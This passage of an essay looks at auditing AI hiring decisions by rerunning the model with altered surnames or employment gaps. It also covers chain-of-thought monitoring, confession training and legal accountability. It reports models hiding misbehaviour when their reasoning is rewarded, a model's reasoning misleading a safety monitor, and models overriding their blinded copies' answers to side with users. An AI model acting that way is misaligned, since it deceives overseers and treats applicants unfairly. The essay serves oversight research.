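| Surname changed | 40 | 30 points | 17 to 43 points |

The surname clearly affected the decision. The two edited versions differ by 26 points, with an interval of 13 to 39, so the model gave the weaker influence as its reason. The investigator can't say that this reason was entirely false, because the gap may have had no effect or a moderate one. She would need roughly 1,000 runs of each version to reduce the margin for the gap to about 4 points.

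The result is less definite about this one applicant, because chance also affects the decision. With the original surname, 70 of 100 reruns ended in rejection and 30 in an interview. With the other surname, only 40 of 100 ended in rejection, so at least 30 of the original 70 rejections must have depended on the name. The number could be as high as 60, if every run that led to an interview under the new name would have ended in rejection under the old one. The probability that the surname caused this particular rejection is therefore between 43% and 86%, even before allowing for sampling error. A court could not firmly conclude from this whether the surname more likely than not made the difference for this applicant, but it would have good evidence that the surname influenced the system's decisions.

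Changing one fact at a time can also miss causes when either one is enough to produce the result. Suppose the model rejects another application in 90 of 100 runs. It still rejects it 88 times without the gap and 87 times under a new surname, so an investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither factor mattered much. Another 100 runs with both changes would show that this was wrong, because the model would reject the application only 30 times.

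### Objections to the test

A rerun shows what the model tends to do from the same starting point, which may differ from what it did originally. For a short hiring decision, that is close to what an investigator wants to know. For an agent that worked for hours on live systems, the investigator has to simulate the systems' responses, and the agent may behave differently as a result. Restarting partway through a stored chain of thought avoids some of this, but if an applicant's surname had already made the reasoning harsher, changing it after that point would make its effect look smaller than it was.

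Edits can also look unnatural or change more than one thing. Removing an employment gap requires extending an earlier job, which adds experience, or shifting the dates, which changes the applicant's apparent age. A new surname may clash with the applicant's first name or languages. Investigators can try several surnames and more than one way of closing the gap. They can also make a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the house number. If that edit shifts the rejection rate by 10 points, a 12-point shift from changing the surname is only weak evidence that the surname matters.

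The most serious practical objection is that outsiders may have no access to the model. The applicant can't run the employer's system, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. A court or regulator could order the employer to run the test, or have an independent laboratory run it in confidence. The parties should agree beforehand on the edits and the number of runs. Otherwise the employer could keep trying surnames until one made no difference and report only that result.

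None of these problems is worse than what investigators face with people, whose decisions nobody can rerun.

### Fixing the criteria first

Overseers would rather prevent a biased decision than diagnose one. In Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 study of hiring, people redefined what the job required to suit the candidate they preferred. When participants in a further experiment committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

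The result supports Uhlmann and Cohen's account of the cause, since people couldn't change criteria they had already fixed. But a reviewer could still be biased in judging whether an applicant met the criteria, or could choose criteria that disadvantage one group from the start.

For a model, the obvious equivalent is an instruction to disregard race and gender. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that this works badly. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's gender and race to make 520 versions, and added a blinded version of each decision that mentioned neither. They then measured each model's leaning towards yes as

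$$L = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

On average, adding race and gender moved this figure up or down by 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. An increase of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 79%, and an increase of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. These averages count movement in either direction, and the models' systematic preferences for particular groups were smaller.

Telling the models not to discriminate reduced some of those preferences but moved individual decisions further from the blinded ones. Asking what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender produced the largest gaps, averaging 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. In one scholarship scenario, this prompt switched GPT-4.1's preference from male applicants to female ones. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. People also can't accurately estimate what they would have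 thought without a piece of information, even when they are paid to try.

Sending the case without the sensitive details to a fresh copy of the same model did work, because the copy couldn't use a surname or gender it never received. But when the models prepared these requests themselves, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18 to 33% of them, and Qwen did so far more often. A separate program should therefore do the redacting, though even that won't remove indirect clues such as attendance at a women's college.

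The researchers also found that a model sometimes saw its blinded copy's answer and overrode it, in some cases to side with the user. They call this knowing bias. Whether or not "knowing" is the right word, the record in such cases shows that the model had the blinded answer and departed from it. This is much better evidence than the model's failure to mention a surname.

The order in which the decision-maker receives information is the part of Uhlmann and Cohen's method that carries over best to AI. An employer could use one run of a model to turn the job description into criteria, store the criteria with a time stamp, and use separate runs to apply them to applications without names. The employer shouldn't assume that stating criteria will commit a model to them as it might a person.

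### Accountability for process

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that people tend to think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain a decision, provided they don't know what the audience wants to hear and regard its questions as legitimate. If they find out only after committing themselves, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. Asking a reviewer for her reasons after a complaint is therefore likely to produce a defence of her decision.

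The review also distinguishes accountability for process, where people answer for how they reached a decision, from accountability for outcome, where they answer for how it turned out. People who answer only for outcomes are more inclined to stick with a failing course of action, while those who answer for process tend to weigh the evidence more evenly.

Later work complicates that advice. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, which Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017, people accountable for outcomes forecast more accurately than those accountable for process, although process accountability helped people share useful knowledge. But forecasters find out whether they were right, while a firm rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Process is therefore the more practical standard for hiring, with outcomes across many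 applicants as a check.

The findings apply directly to the people who run an AI system. An employer can tell its recruiters from the start that it will examine how they checked the model's recommendations. The findings don't apply in the same way to the model, since nothing in them suggests that it would want to avoid embarrassment in front of an audience. The nearest equivalent is to reward a model in training for reasoning that looks sound, but this can teach it to hide misbehaviour, as in the experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues. Overseers can check whether a model followed the required steps, but they shouldn't train it to please whoever reads its reasoning.

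### The chain of thought as a record made at the time

A model writes its chain of thought before acting, so a monitor can read it during the task and step in if it expresses a worrying intention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that the text may not fully match a model's internal computation but says the two are often meaningfully related.

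OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. An intervention test changes something that affects the model's behaviour and checks whether a monitor can detect the influence from the reasoning. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals how the model reached its result, and an outcome-property test checks whether it reveals some feature of the result, such as a hidden flaw. The researchers warn that different training methods or data, or larger systems, could make the reasoning less revealing. OpenAI has since released many of these tests, so other developers can make the same measurements, and has added results for several earlier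 models to those models' safety documents.

A monitor would also be of little use if models could freely control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested this ability on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The current frontier models among the 13 tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 5% of attempts when asked to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

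The models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. Longer reasoning reduced control, and further training cut it more than tenfold in one small model. OpenAI doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. The company now reports the measure for new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

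This is good evidence against the danger that a model deliberately edits its reasoning to deceive a monitor, though OpenAI says the evidence is indirect, because avoiding a word on request isn't the same as hiding a goal. It is much weaker evidence against confabulation, which requires no control over reasoning. A model can leave out a surname that influenced its decision without suppressing anything, if the surname never surfaced in its reasoning. Even a model with a control score of zero could produce an explanation that cites an irrelevant employment gap, without any intent to deceive.

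Monitors can also miss harmful conduct. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in a similar way. A sensible safeguard is to judge the actions before and after reading the reasoning, record both judgements, and investigate any large difference between them.

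### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train a model to give better accounts of its behavior afterward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version. After answering, the model writes a second text reporting whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. A separate model judges the confession's accuracy, and training rewards accuracy whether or not the model behaved well. OpenAI's researchers, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its original answer.

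*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that, in situations designed to elicit cheating or invented facts, the version of GPT-5 trained to confess was much more likely to admit misbehaviour. The paper adds that confessions, like other monitoring tools, may become less effective if developers use them to train the bad behaviour away. Such training could teach the model to stop confessing.

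The method depends on the model having something to report. OpenAI argues that confessions are easy to produce because a model that did something wrong on purpose can supply the evidence, and that this should be easier the more flagrant the offence. It also found that the rate of honest confession depended on why the model had failed to follow instructions. An unnoticed bias is the opposite of a flagrant offence. A model that has never registered the surname as an influence can honestly report no wrongdoing, and overseers could mistake that confession, stored in the fourth layer of the record, for evidence that the decision was unbiased.

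Investigators should therefore give more weight to a confession that admits something than to one that doesn't, because an admission gives them a specific claim to check against the other layers.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Until recently, a model that needed many steps had to write most of them as text. In September 2026, reports emerged that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a network repeat part of its computation on its own internal values before producing the next token. The network can then take more steps without writing them down.

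Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says Astra appears to make only limited use of the technique. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now extend the technique until monitoring became useless. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worried that models would come to reason almost entirely out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring remains a core goal of the company's research.

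If the critics are right, the third layer of the record will contain less information while the other three stay the same. Investigators could still test whether a surname affects a decision, because resampling doesn't need readable reasoning. But they have to know which factors to test. These are obvious in a hiring decision, whereas in a long attack on a computer system the written reasoning may be the only clue to what the agent was trying to do.

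### Does the law need readable reasoning?

Attacks by AI agents from several developers in summer 2026 turned this into a legal question. Citing these attacks, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinise their systems. An earlier report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason: people need to understand the rationale for an agent's decision to contest it or assign liability for it.

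Much of the law depends on what someone knew or intended. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, as Just Security explains. An AI system can't be a defendant, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that independent systems without legal personhood strain doctrines built around human mental states. Still, an AI system's reasoning could show whether it followed its user's instructions or went beyond them, which could help a court decide whom to hold responsible.

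Courts can't read human minds either. Prosecutors can prove what a person knew from circumstantial evidence, and in some cases by showing that the person deliberately avoided learning the facts. The law can also set aside the question of intent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". One proposal in the workshop report would treat an AI's behavior as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same thing. Suppose applicant screeners as a group wrongly reject 2% of applicants, and one system wrongly rejects 5%. Once someone had established which rejections were wrong, a court could find that system's behavior unreasonable from the first layer of the record.

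The reply is convincing where harms are common and the remedy is mainly money. It is less convincing for a rare disaster, which has no meaningful rate, or for an applicant who wants to know about her own case. O'Keefe and Winter have a stronger argument about agents that plan attacks than about biased hiring, because plans are more likely to appear in the text. But readable reasoning alone is not enough of a remedy, since Anthropic could read every word that Mythos 5 wrote and was still misled. It would be better for the law to require a record that lets someone test the reasoning. If a developer chose a design that left no such record, a court could reasonably hold the missing evidence against the developer rather than the injured person.

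### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Many firms have a person check the model's recommendation with the help of the model's explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment on this sort of help, in which 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses, some of which were wrong. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether those responses were right or wrong, so the explanations didn't help them tell the two apart.

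People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The sources and contradictions gave them something to check besides how convincing the text sounded.

These explanations were about facts, not about why a model had made a decision. A recruiter is probably in a worse position, because she can't look up whether the employment gap mattered. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, raises a similar concern about police who hand over their judgement to AI systems, where a mistake could do someone much more harm than losing an interview.

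An employer could have the recruiter record her own view of the application before she sees the model's. It could also replace the model's explanation with something she can check, such as a list of the model's decisions on the last twenty applicants with similar gaps. Finding that the model had treated those applicants inconsistently would be more useful to her than another well-written explanation.

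### What it costs

Storing text is cheap, and so is rerunning a short decision. If a model reads a 5,000-token application and writes 1,000 tokens, 300 runs use 1.5 million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens. At illustrative prices of €3 and €15 per million, they cost €9. The main expense is keeping an old model version available, or rebuilding the systems that a long-running agent worked on. Firms should keep fuller records when more is at stake, and they don't need a full record of every restaurant suggestion. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) expects AI to cut the cost of much compliance work, including automated evaluations of other models, though it can't say how soon.

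Protecting privacy is harder because a useful record contains the whole résumé, and the chain of thought may add guesses about the applicant's health or religion, which she never disclosed. Removing her surname would protect her but would also prevent anyone from testing whether it affected the decision. LawAI reports that in March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office recommended more guidance for federal agencies on privacy when they audit AI models that contain sensitive information, and on storing such data so that they can separate it from the rest. An employer could likewise keep names in a separate encrypted file that only an authorised investigator can open, and delete both that file and the rest of the record on a fixed date. A later date would give applicants more time to complain but would also leave the data exposed to theft for longer.

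Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A full chain of thought could help a competitor train a rival model, which is one reason to publish only summaries. The developer can place the original in escrow with a court or an independent auditor, who could run the test and disclose only the rejection rates. A small employer may have less bargaining power than the developer, so it needs to secure that access in the contract, before any applicant complains.

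How strongly the law pushes firms to bear these costs may depend on what other firms do. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research showing that jurors judging negligence give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its price or effectiveness. As long as few employers keep a record they can rerun, a jury may not consider it careless to have none.
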